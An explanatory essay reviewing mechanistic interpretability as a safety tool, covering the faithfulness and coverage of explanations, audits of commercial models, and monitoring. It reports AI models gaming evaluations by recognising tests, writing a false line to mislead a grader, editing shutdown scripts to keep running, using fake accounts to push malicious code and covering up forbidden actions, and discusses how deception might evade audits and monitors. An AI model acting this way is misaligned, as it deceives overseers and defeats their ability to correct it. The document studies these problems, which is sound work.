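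Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. They used an explanation to build an idealised network, then calculated how far it scores the right answer above the others and how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network's margin is 10 points and these differences can change it by at most 6, the real network must also be right. If they can change it by 12, the calculation doesn't show whether the real network is right. A good explanation should also make the proof quicker than running the network on every input.

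| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Explanation by Stander and colleagues | 0% | not reported |
| Explanation by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many did not fit the new explanation either. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

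They also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions could have refuted the explanation, but passing them was weak evidence that it was right.

This history is encouraging for those who believe that explanations can be faithful, because researchers found the gaps in two explanations and the third comes with a mathematical guarantee for some networks. But the first two teams could test every input, knew the mathematics of the task thoroughly and ran causal experiments, and Stander and colleagues still described an incomplete explanation as complete. With a language model, nobody can list every input, and no formula defines an honest output.

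An explanation does not have to be completely faithful to be useful, however. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small was missing pieces, yet they used it to predict correctly which sentences would cause the model to make mistakes. A developer needs an explanation to be right only about whatever the decision depends on, but the three teams' experience gives little confidence that a developer could tell when it is.

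### Whether they can cover what matters

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes to extend current methods until researchers can give a model the equivalent of a brain scan, with a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power. By then, Anthropic's researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and were using AI to label features. They had also begun to trace circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

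He acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a small number.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the goal itself is mistaken. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and they see no reason to expect that a large network will break down into parts that people can follow. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, so an explanation that fits in someone's head would have to compress the model about a billionfold. If that were possible, they argue, nobody would have needed such a big model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous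 ones. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

But an explanation doesn't have to fit into one person's head. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on an essay by Charbel-Raphaël, estimated that a full account of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Researchers could look things up in it without reading it all. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that people built these networks, which are closed and deterministic, and that biologists study much messier systems without being discouraged. That is a good reason to try, but it gives little indication of how far researchers will get. Greenblatt thought they were very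 far from such an account.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is much stronger against claims about a whole model, such as the claim that nothing in it would lead it to deceive people, than against narrower claims. To explain why a model gets a certain kind of question wrong, a researcher may need to understand only a few components.

### From "we found none" to "there are none"

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) criticises enumerative safety, a plan to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Its main objection is that danger comes from what the features do together and what the model does in the world, rather than from the features themselves. A feature for guns may belong to a system that recognises guns in order to report them. Any model trained on novels will represent lying, so finding such a feature doesn't show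 that the model lies.

Now suppose that auditors search a model and report that they found no deception circuit. There are several ways for this to be true of a deceptive model:

- The circuit lies in a part of the computation that the tools don't capture. Charbel-Raphaël mentions sparse autoencoders that reconstruct only 65% of the variation in a model's activations.
- The circuit was inactive during the search. A factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning to. Charbel-Raphaël takes this comparison from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher.
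- The auditors saw the circuit but misunderstood it, as two skilled teams partly misunderstood a network with one hidden layer.
- The model has no separate circuit for deception. It deceives by using its ordinary abilities to plan and to predict what people will believe.

A clean result still counts for something. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model contains such a circuit, and let $s$ be the probability that the auditors would find it if it were there. If they never raise a false alarm, the probability that the circuit exists despite a clean result is

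$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With a made-up starting probability of 10%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of finding a circuit that exists | Probability of a circuit after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | 0.1% |

An audit that would catch half of all such circuits nearly halves the probability, which is useful but far from enough to certify a model. To get down to 0.1%, the auditors would have to catch more than 99% of them and know that they could. To show this by experiment with 95% confidence, they would have to test the method on about 330 models known to be deceptive and miss none. Researchers would have to make most of these models deceptive on purpose, and planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arose by itself.

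Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, considers this one of the deepest problems with the approach. It is unclear whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. A commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda agreed that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers use now. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and their exact values can carry information that nobody has noticed. Another commenter estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20–50% of the small parts of models they are meant to explain.

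A company that overestimates a clean audit can end up at greater risk than if it had done no audit. Suppose that the probability of deception is 10%, as before, that every deceptive model would cause a disaster if unmonitored, and that monitoring the model's outputs would prevent 60% of those disasters. The risk of disaster is then 4%. If auditors who would catch half of all deception circuits find nothing, the probability of deception falls to 5.3%. The risk of disaster falls to about 2.1% if the company keeps monitoring, but rises to 5.3% if it decides that monitoring is no longer necessary and stops.

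Barez and colleagues list false confidence of this kind among the main risks of mechanistic interpretability. This confidence can also spread beyond the company. Charbel-Raphaël quotes the researcher Stephen Casper complaining that at least one policy memo dismissed safety advocates by claiming that mechanistic interpretability had been solved.

Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the essay and took some of it back. He conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, that the claim that listing features was hopeless had been too confident, and that the essay had ignored some of the value of understanding models. He kept the warning about false assurance and the point that a complete list of features would not reveal which of them are dangerous.

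### Whether they can arrive in time

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI, and by his own dates it is close. In 2025 he bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's more ambitious target was to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. To gain time, he recommends export controls on chips, which he thinks could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability.

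Others judge the field's record more harshly. Hendrycks and Hiscott review a decade of interpretability methods that excited people and then disappointed them, and conclude that the returns have been close to zero. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods it can test on today's models.

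One reply is that interpretability can improve safety gradually. Amodei argues that each advance lets researchers diagnose a few more problems, and Nanda points out that a method could be worthwhile if it made the first very powerful systems safer, even if it failed on anything smarter. The other reply is that AI will do the research. Nanda admits having no idea what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would achieve, and therefore hedges the prediction that interpretability will never be fully reliable. But if AI systems write the explanations, somebody has to check that those systems are honest and competent, which is the problem the explanations were meant to solve.

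Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël, rejected the demand for a timetable. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. This argument may well justify the research, but it can't reassure a company that must decide next month whether to release a model.

### Whether they reveal what behaviour does not

Deception is the standard example of something that behavioural tests might miss. Amodei compares testing for it to asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from the answers, but nobody would rely on them. A safe model and a dangerous one could give identical answers in every test a company runs and differ only in a situation it never tried. Analysing the test results could not distinguish them, but examining their internals might. Nanda's list includes an analogy for why a model would find it hard to hide deception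 from such an examination. Training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not usually on how it represents its thoughts. Similarly, if aliens were reading a person's mind, that person would not know how to think a deceptive thought that the aliens' instruments couldn't detect.

Amodei therefore wants companies to treat interpretability like a test set, the data that developers hold back from training to check the result fairly. If developers trained a model against an interpretability signal, that signal would no longer be independent evidence about the model. The experiments with continuously updated probes suggest that this rule may be too strict for traits such as harmfulness, though perhaps not for deception.

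The practical record favours behavioural methods. Charbel-Raphaël's rule was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. In the later review, Charbel-Raphaël was less sure that this would stay true, but still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary ones at a practical goal outside toy tasks. The first important demonstrations of deceptive AI came from prompting models and watching what they did. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without anyone identifying a circuit, as far as the public knows.

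Behavioural tests can also involve more than asking a model questions. Nanda suggests reading a model's written reasoning, or editing it so that it concludes the model is not being tested. Testers can also look for inconsistencies between the answers of many copies of a model that can't coordinate, or set traps that give the model an apparent chance to misbehave. Nanda thinks people who insist on interpretability hold behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability doesn't meet either. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, roughly defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

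*The limited upside of interpretability* objects on more theoretical grounds that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in some environment may be to run it there, because studying its internals provides no shortcut. Even if this is right, interpretability could still be useful, since nobody can safely run a possibly dangerous model in the situation people fear most.

Interpretability can be useful even if it is weaker than behavioural testing, as long as it catches deceptive models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal tests miss 50%. If the misses are unrelated, only 10% of deceptive models pass both. If the internal tests catch only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 20% still pass both. The overlap is likely to be large when researchers build an internal detector from examples of deception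 that they found by watching behaviour. Nanda's case for keeping interpretability in the portfolio rests on the hope that its errors are at least partly independent of those of other methods. Researchers can measure this only on models that they already know to be deceptive or honest.

Potts imagines being personally responsible for judging a model's risk. In the near term, Potts would rely on large and varied teams trying to make the model misbehave, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because adversarial testing will eventually fail as the stakes rise.

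### Whether developers will act

An audit gives a company what Nanda calls a mulligan, a free second attempt. If the model looks misaligned, the company can try again instead of deploying it. This helps only if the company understands the fault well enough to avoid repeating it and can tolerate the delay while competitors continue.

Amodei compares resisting commercial pressure to stopping a freight train with a toe, and he thinks a slowdown would be barely possible even with compelling evidence of danger. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence, because it might detect a model's deceptive reasoning as it happens. A reader of Nanda's 2025 post doubted that such evidence would persuade anyone. A pattern of activations that only experts can read, and that they might interpret differently, is a poor basis for cancelling a product.

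This objection is weaker than it looks, because researchers can often turn an internal finding into a behavioural one, and a developer who won't act on a picture of activations may well act on a transcript. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to construct prompts that confuse GPT-2 small. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, in another reply to Charbel-Raphaël, hopes for tools that would make this routine by identifying the facts a model's answer depends on, so that testers could construct cases that change the answer when it should stay the same.

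A result that shows no problems is more worrying because it is easy to act on. Companies want to release their models, so they have a motive to accept reassuring findings quickly and to question alarming ones. Amodei does not want governments to require interpretability tests yet, since it isn't clear what a law should require. He suggests that governments instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Outsiders could then judge whether a company had wrongly concluded that its model was safe because its tests found no problems.

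### Whether a circuit's history tells researchers more

Three of the theories on Nanda's list involve watching a model as it trains: forecasting sudden changes, intervening when something goes wrong, and abandoning runs that look misaligned. The best argument for them is that a model may start to pursue the wrong goal before it is capable enough to hide this, so an early checkpoint could be easier to interpret than the finished model. Stopping a run early also saves money, which gives the developer more attempts.

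Charbel-Raphaël objects that interpretability explains surprises after they happen. Researchers saw grokking in test scores and only then looked for the mechanism. They could already see from the loss that models suddenly learn to copy repeated text, and the discovery of induction heads identified the part responsible. Charbel-Raphaël stood by this criticism in the later review. Howe's alarm has since given advance warning, but only in tiny models.

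The group-operation networks let us compare what researchers learned from a circuit's training history with what they learned from its final form. Stander and colleagues followed a neuron through training and saw its responses settle into a clean pattern between steps 100,000 and 130,000. This showed when the circuit formed, but not which of the rival explanations of its function was correct. Studying the finished circuit, however, did explain something about training. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size, and nobody knew why. Wu and colleagues worked out that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one, so the circuit that needs fewer neurons forms more often.

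A circuit's history answers different questions from its final form, and isn't generally more informative. To judge whether a model will mislead a user today, an auditor needs to know what its circuits do now. The auditor also needs to know what produced the fault when judging whether it will return after more fine-tuning or appear in the next model trained the same way. History can also correct a false impression of stability, as when Singh and colleagues found that second-layer induction heads hardly changed while the strategy they belonged to was replaced.

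### What a modest claim needs, and what a strong one needs

People who argue about whether interpretability makes AI safe often mean either the modest claim that it adds useful evidence to other methods or the strong claim that it can certify a model as safe. The two claims require different versions of the premises.

| Premise | To add useful evidence | To certify safety |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Explanations are right about the part that a decision depends on | They are right about everything that could cause serious harm |
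| Coverage | They cover some dangerous behaviours | They cover all of them, including ones nobody has thought of |
| Time and scale | They inform some decisions about models in use | They are complete for each frontier model before its release |
| Beyond behaviour | Some of their errors differ from those of behavioural tests | They catch nearly everything that behavioural tests miss |
| Action | Somebody changes a decision and keeps the other safeguards | The company withholds any model that fails |
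| History | Not needed | Needed if the certificate is to survive further training |

The modest claim doesn't require anyone to reverse-engineer a whole model, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression does little to weaken it. They support working with patterns of activity across many neurons, which also means looking inside the model. The modest claim could still fail if easier behavioural tests provide much of the same information, or if a company treats a clean result as permission to drop its other precautions.

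The strong claim requires complete coverage, and nobody has achieved that even for the simplest networks in this section, about half of which remain unexplained. Few people in this debate defend the strong claim. Amodei asks for a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, which is much less than certification. Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

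## What looking inside models has contributed in practice

Developers have used internal methods to audit commercial models since 2025, so we can use that experience to check the modest claim that these methods add useful evidence. Some audits changed what a developer believed about a model. In others, reading the model's output or searching its training data worked just as well.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

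When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It behaved well when it recognised a test, so the tests no longer measured how it would behave elsewhere.

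A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey then repeated the tests while subtracting a steering vector, a direction that represented being tested, from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Anthropic did something similar in its audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that researchers ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then took the difference between the activations. They could do this without identifying a circuit, so they didn't need to know how the model detects that it is being tested or what later layers do with that information.

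The 8% comes from alignment tests, which put a model in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Ordinary users rarely do this, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction also removed the awareness only partly, which would make the figure too low. But pushing activations away from their usual values can disturb behaviour in other ways, which could make it too high. Still, the audit showed Anthropic before release that 0% was the wrong number to rely on.

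A simpler method is to write more realistic tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations for Opus 4.6. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. Signs of evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Rewriting prompts requires no access to activations, but checking whether it worked is harder, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

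### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this unwritten awareness with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of two more copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards a close match, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

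$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always gave the average, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

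The two copies could score well by using a private code, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the text is true or even readable. The researchers guarded against this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. Without that step, the text in some early runs became garbled even as the score improved. The researchers also paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

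The explanations still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Researchers can check such claims against the passage, but they have no equivalent check for claims about the model's suspicions or plans, which are what an auditor wants to know about.

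So they tested the method indirectly, by changing things that should make the model more or less likely to think it was being tested. They rewrote prompts, steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and compared test transcripts with real use. The measure moved in the expected direction each time.

For each transcript, researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation of any token referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rates for two evaluations: 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. In real conversations on Claude's website, the rate was below 1%.

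The 5% line is rather weak. It comes from 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations just above the line may not show awareness. The rates of 16% and 26% are above that range and are stronger evidence.

The method also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. The answers ran to thousands of tokens, and a sample of 50 tokens usually missed the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, rather than as the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

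An easier option would be to show the model the transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this or a simple probe might work, but caution that a model asked this way could notice clues it had missed the first time, or answer dishonestly. Those are good reasons to want an internal measure, but they do not show that this one is more accurate.

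### What the audits found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the explanations referred to the language of the answer well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

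The model seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker from the start, on very little evidence. This suggested that someone had translated some prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. A script that compares the language of each prompt with that of its answer would also have found them, with much less effort. The explanations helped because the researchers could tell from them which of many possible faults to look for.

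In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a training task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The explanations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output did neither. Anyone who read the code carefully could have caught the false line, but the explanations added evidence about its purpose. This matters because a careless mistake and an attempt to fool a grader need different remedies.

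Since the explanations can be wrong, the researchers also looked for causal evidence. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the explanation at the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Steering the model with the difference between the vectors made odd answers much more common, and worked better than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering can't have worked simply by promoting the words in the edit. However, this is a toy problem, and the model's behaviour on the prompt is brittle.

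### Finding a hidden goal

Researchers can't easily measure how often an auditing method works unless they already know what is wrong with the model. So in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a fault they had chosen. They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 errors supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. These errors included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and, more harmfully, scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

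Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The result suggests that access to a model's internals and training data helps investigators, but it does not show which of the two mattered.

Later work suggests that the data mattered most. Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. The agents succeeded when they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the faulty model's own data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from this that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way of searching the documents.

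The researchers repeated the experiment with tools trained only on generic text. To win, an agent had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models, and listing the model's odd habits was not enough. According to Anthropic, agents that had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found that the explanations of the model's activations mentioned reward-model bias.

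A 13% success rate is low for a single audit, but audits can be repeated. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% at a 3% success rate. However, runs that use the same tools on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

Two features of the experiment may make the new method look better than it is. The verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had the invented study in its weights and may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence that the method reads activations accurately, but it is not a drawback for an auditor, since a company can copy its own model in the same way. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because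 they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

Search, the simplest tool, beat all the others when agents used it on the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, found them almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause, and the autoencoder did help them. It seems most valuable when the auditor doesn't know where to look, or when no particular document is the cause.

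### Tracing a circuit in a commercial model

None of these results required anyone to identify a circuit. Researchers use attribution graphs to look for circuits, one prompt at a time. They first train a substitute for the model's MLPs that computes with sparse features. Then they run the prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the weak connections. The remaining connections form a diagram like the one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

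Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 and judged that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen these prompts themselves, and they cautioned that even the successful diagrams captured only part of what the model was doing. The original method also took attention patterns as given. It could show that information had moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier position, so its explanation of an induction head would leave out the matching step.

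Researchers found that Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes in advance. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same thing in Opus 4.6 using their text explanations. When they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and steered the model with the difference, the rhyme changed in about half the attempts.

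The clearest use of an attribution graph in a safety audit involved a calculation by Opus 4.6. Automated behavioural tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

Text explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and was relying on that answer. The attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output. The text explanations mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that moment and had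 not planned to deceive anyone.

This is roughly what supporters of mechanistic explanation hope for, since it distinguishes between two explanations of the same suspicious output. But the graph confirmed a hypothesis from a quicker method, after behavioural tests had found the problem, and it covers a single prompt. Researchers could test part of the explanation without looking inside the model, by giving it sums that are too hard to do without the tool and checking whether it then reports the tool's answer.

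### Where simpler methods were enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Among other things, it hoped that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can use any direction in the activations. That would help detect harmful requests, because attackers keep inventing new ways to phrase them. Smith reports that these classifiers mostly did not work better, and that results on making models forget information were similarly poor.

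A sparse autoencoder's features reproduce the activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses only the features is missing some information. The DeepMind team came to regret tracking the size of this error, because nobody knew how small it had to be for a practical task. Natural language autoencoders also learn by reconstructing activations, and it is similarly unclear whether their reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are good enough for practical tasks. The audit of the hidden goal is better evidence that they are useful than any reconstruction score. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers had not thought to look for.

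One study investigated shutdown resistance without needing internal methods. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models edited the shutdown script so that they could continue, which looked like self-preservation. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of the DeepMind team read the written reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was treating the maths problems as its main instruction and the shutdown as an obstacle. The resistance disappeared when they stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority. The same change worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

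The DeepMind researchers had the skills and access to look for a self-preservation circuit, but clarifying the prompt answered the question faster. The result does not rule out self-preservation in other set-ups. It also depended on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to its behaviour.

When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in April 2025, users noticed within days and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI later explained that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It partly blamed a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A check of the model's internals, perhaps with persona vectors, might have caught the problem before release. A behavioural test for sycophancy might have caught it too, but OpenAI did not yet use one to decide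 whether to release a model.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Companies now deploy models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual safeguard, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. The institute's pre-release testing indicates that several properties this safeguard depends on are weakening.

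Developers have seen the same trend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which can leave less for a monitor to read. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some made-up numbers show why this makes internal monitoring more valuable. If reading a model's output and reasoning catches 80% of harmful actions, and an internal monitor catches half of the rest, the monitor adds 10 percentage points. If reading catches only 40%, the same monitor adds 30 points. This assumes that the monitor works as well on models that write less, which researchers would have to test for each new model.

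Recent incidents have added to the demand for interpretability. Lindsey mentions AI systems that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and models that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, including which parts of its situation caused it to. Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into these investigations in 2026.

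A test of Claude Mythos 5 shows both the need to look inside models and the difficulty of doing so. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used the accounts to try to make a real developer approve the code during a test by the AI Security Institute. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models did so because of better training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic had faced the same question with Sonnet 4.5, and after a year of better tools the two organisations evidently still don't agree on an answer.

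Methods that examine model internals are also moving from audits into routine monitoring. In May 2026, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders too compute-intensive for monitoring at scale, because they generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation. At 300 tokens per description, covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens, while a sample of 50 positions would take 15,000. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

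### An outside view of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It also claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. The audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were alignment assessments of this kind.

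The report rates each of these four arguments as making hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which strengthens the case only if they don't share the same weaknesses. Evaluation awareness could undermine at least two of them, because Anthropic also relied on tests to learn how its earlier models behaved. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

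METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

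The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR was judging Anthropic's whole argument, and interpretability is only one part of it. Still, if looking inside a model could already establish that it has no dangerous tendencies, the reassurance would not have to come mainly from what the model is unable to do, which becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

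### How much of this depends on circuits

| Case | What researchers used | Simpler method | Did they identify a circuit? | Did they study how one formed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 audit | A steering vector | More realistic tests | No | No |
| Answers in the wrong language | Activations as text | Checking the training data for mismatches | No | No, but they found the cause in the data |
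| Hidden goal | Activations as text | Searching the right training data, which worked better | No | No |
| Ignored tool result | Activations as text, then an attribution graph | Harder sums | Partly, for one prompt | No |
| Detecting harmful requests | Sparse autoencoder features | An ordinary probe, which did about as well or better | No | No |
| Shutdown resistance | Written reasoning and a new prompt | This was the simple method | No | No |
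| GPT-4o sycophancy | Users' reports and a review of the training changes | This was the simple method | No | No |
| Production monitors | Activations as text | Reading outputs and reasoning | Not required | Not required |

Of these successes, only the case of the ignored tool result depends on a circuit, which researchers used to check an explanation they already had. The others come from reading or changing what a model represents. Circuit research has contributed to these indirectly, because researchers learned to look for directions in activations partly by taking small transformers apart.

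No success in the table depends on knowing how a circuit forms. The wrong-language case comes closest, because researchers traced a fault to its origin in training and could remove the cause. They connected a representation in the model directly to bad examples in the data, without needing to know which heads or MLPs had learned from those examples, or in what order.

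## Benefits and harms outside safety research

People affected by a model may have a legal right to know why it treated them as it did, even though they cannot retrain or withdraw a faulty model as the company responsible for it can. Scientists also want to understand a model's internals to learn from it, engineers to build a better one, and attackers to get past its safeguards.

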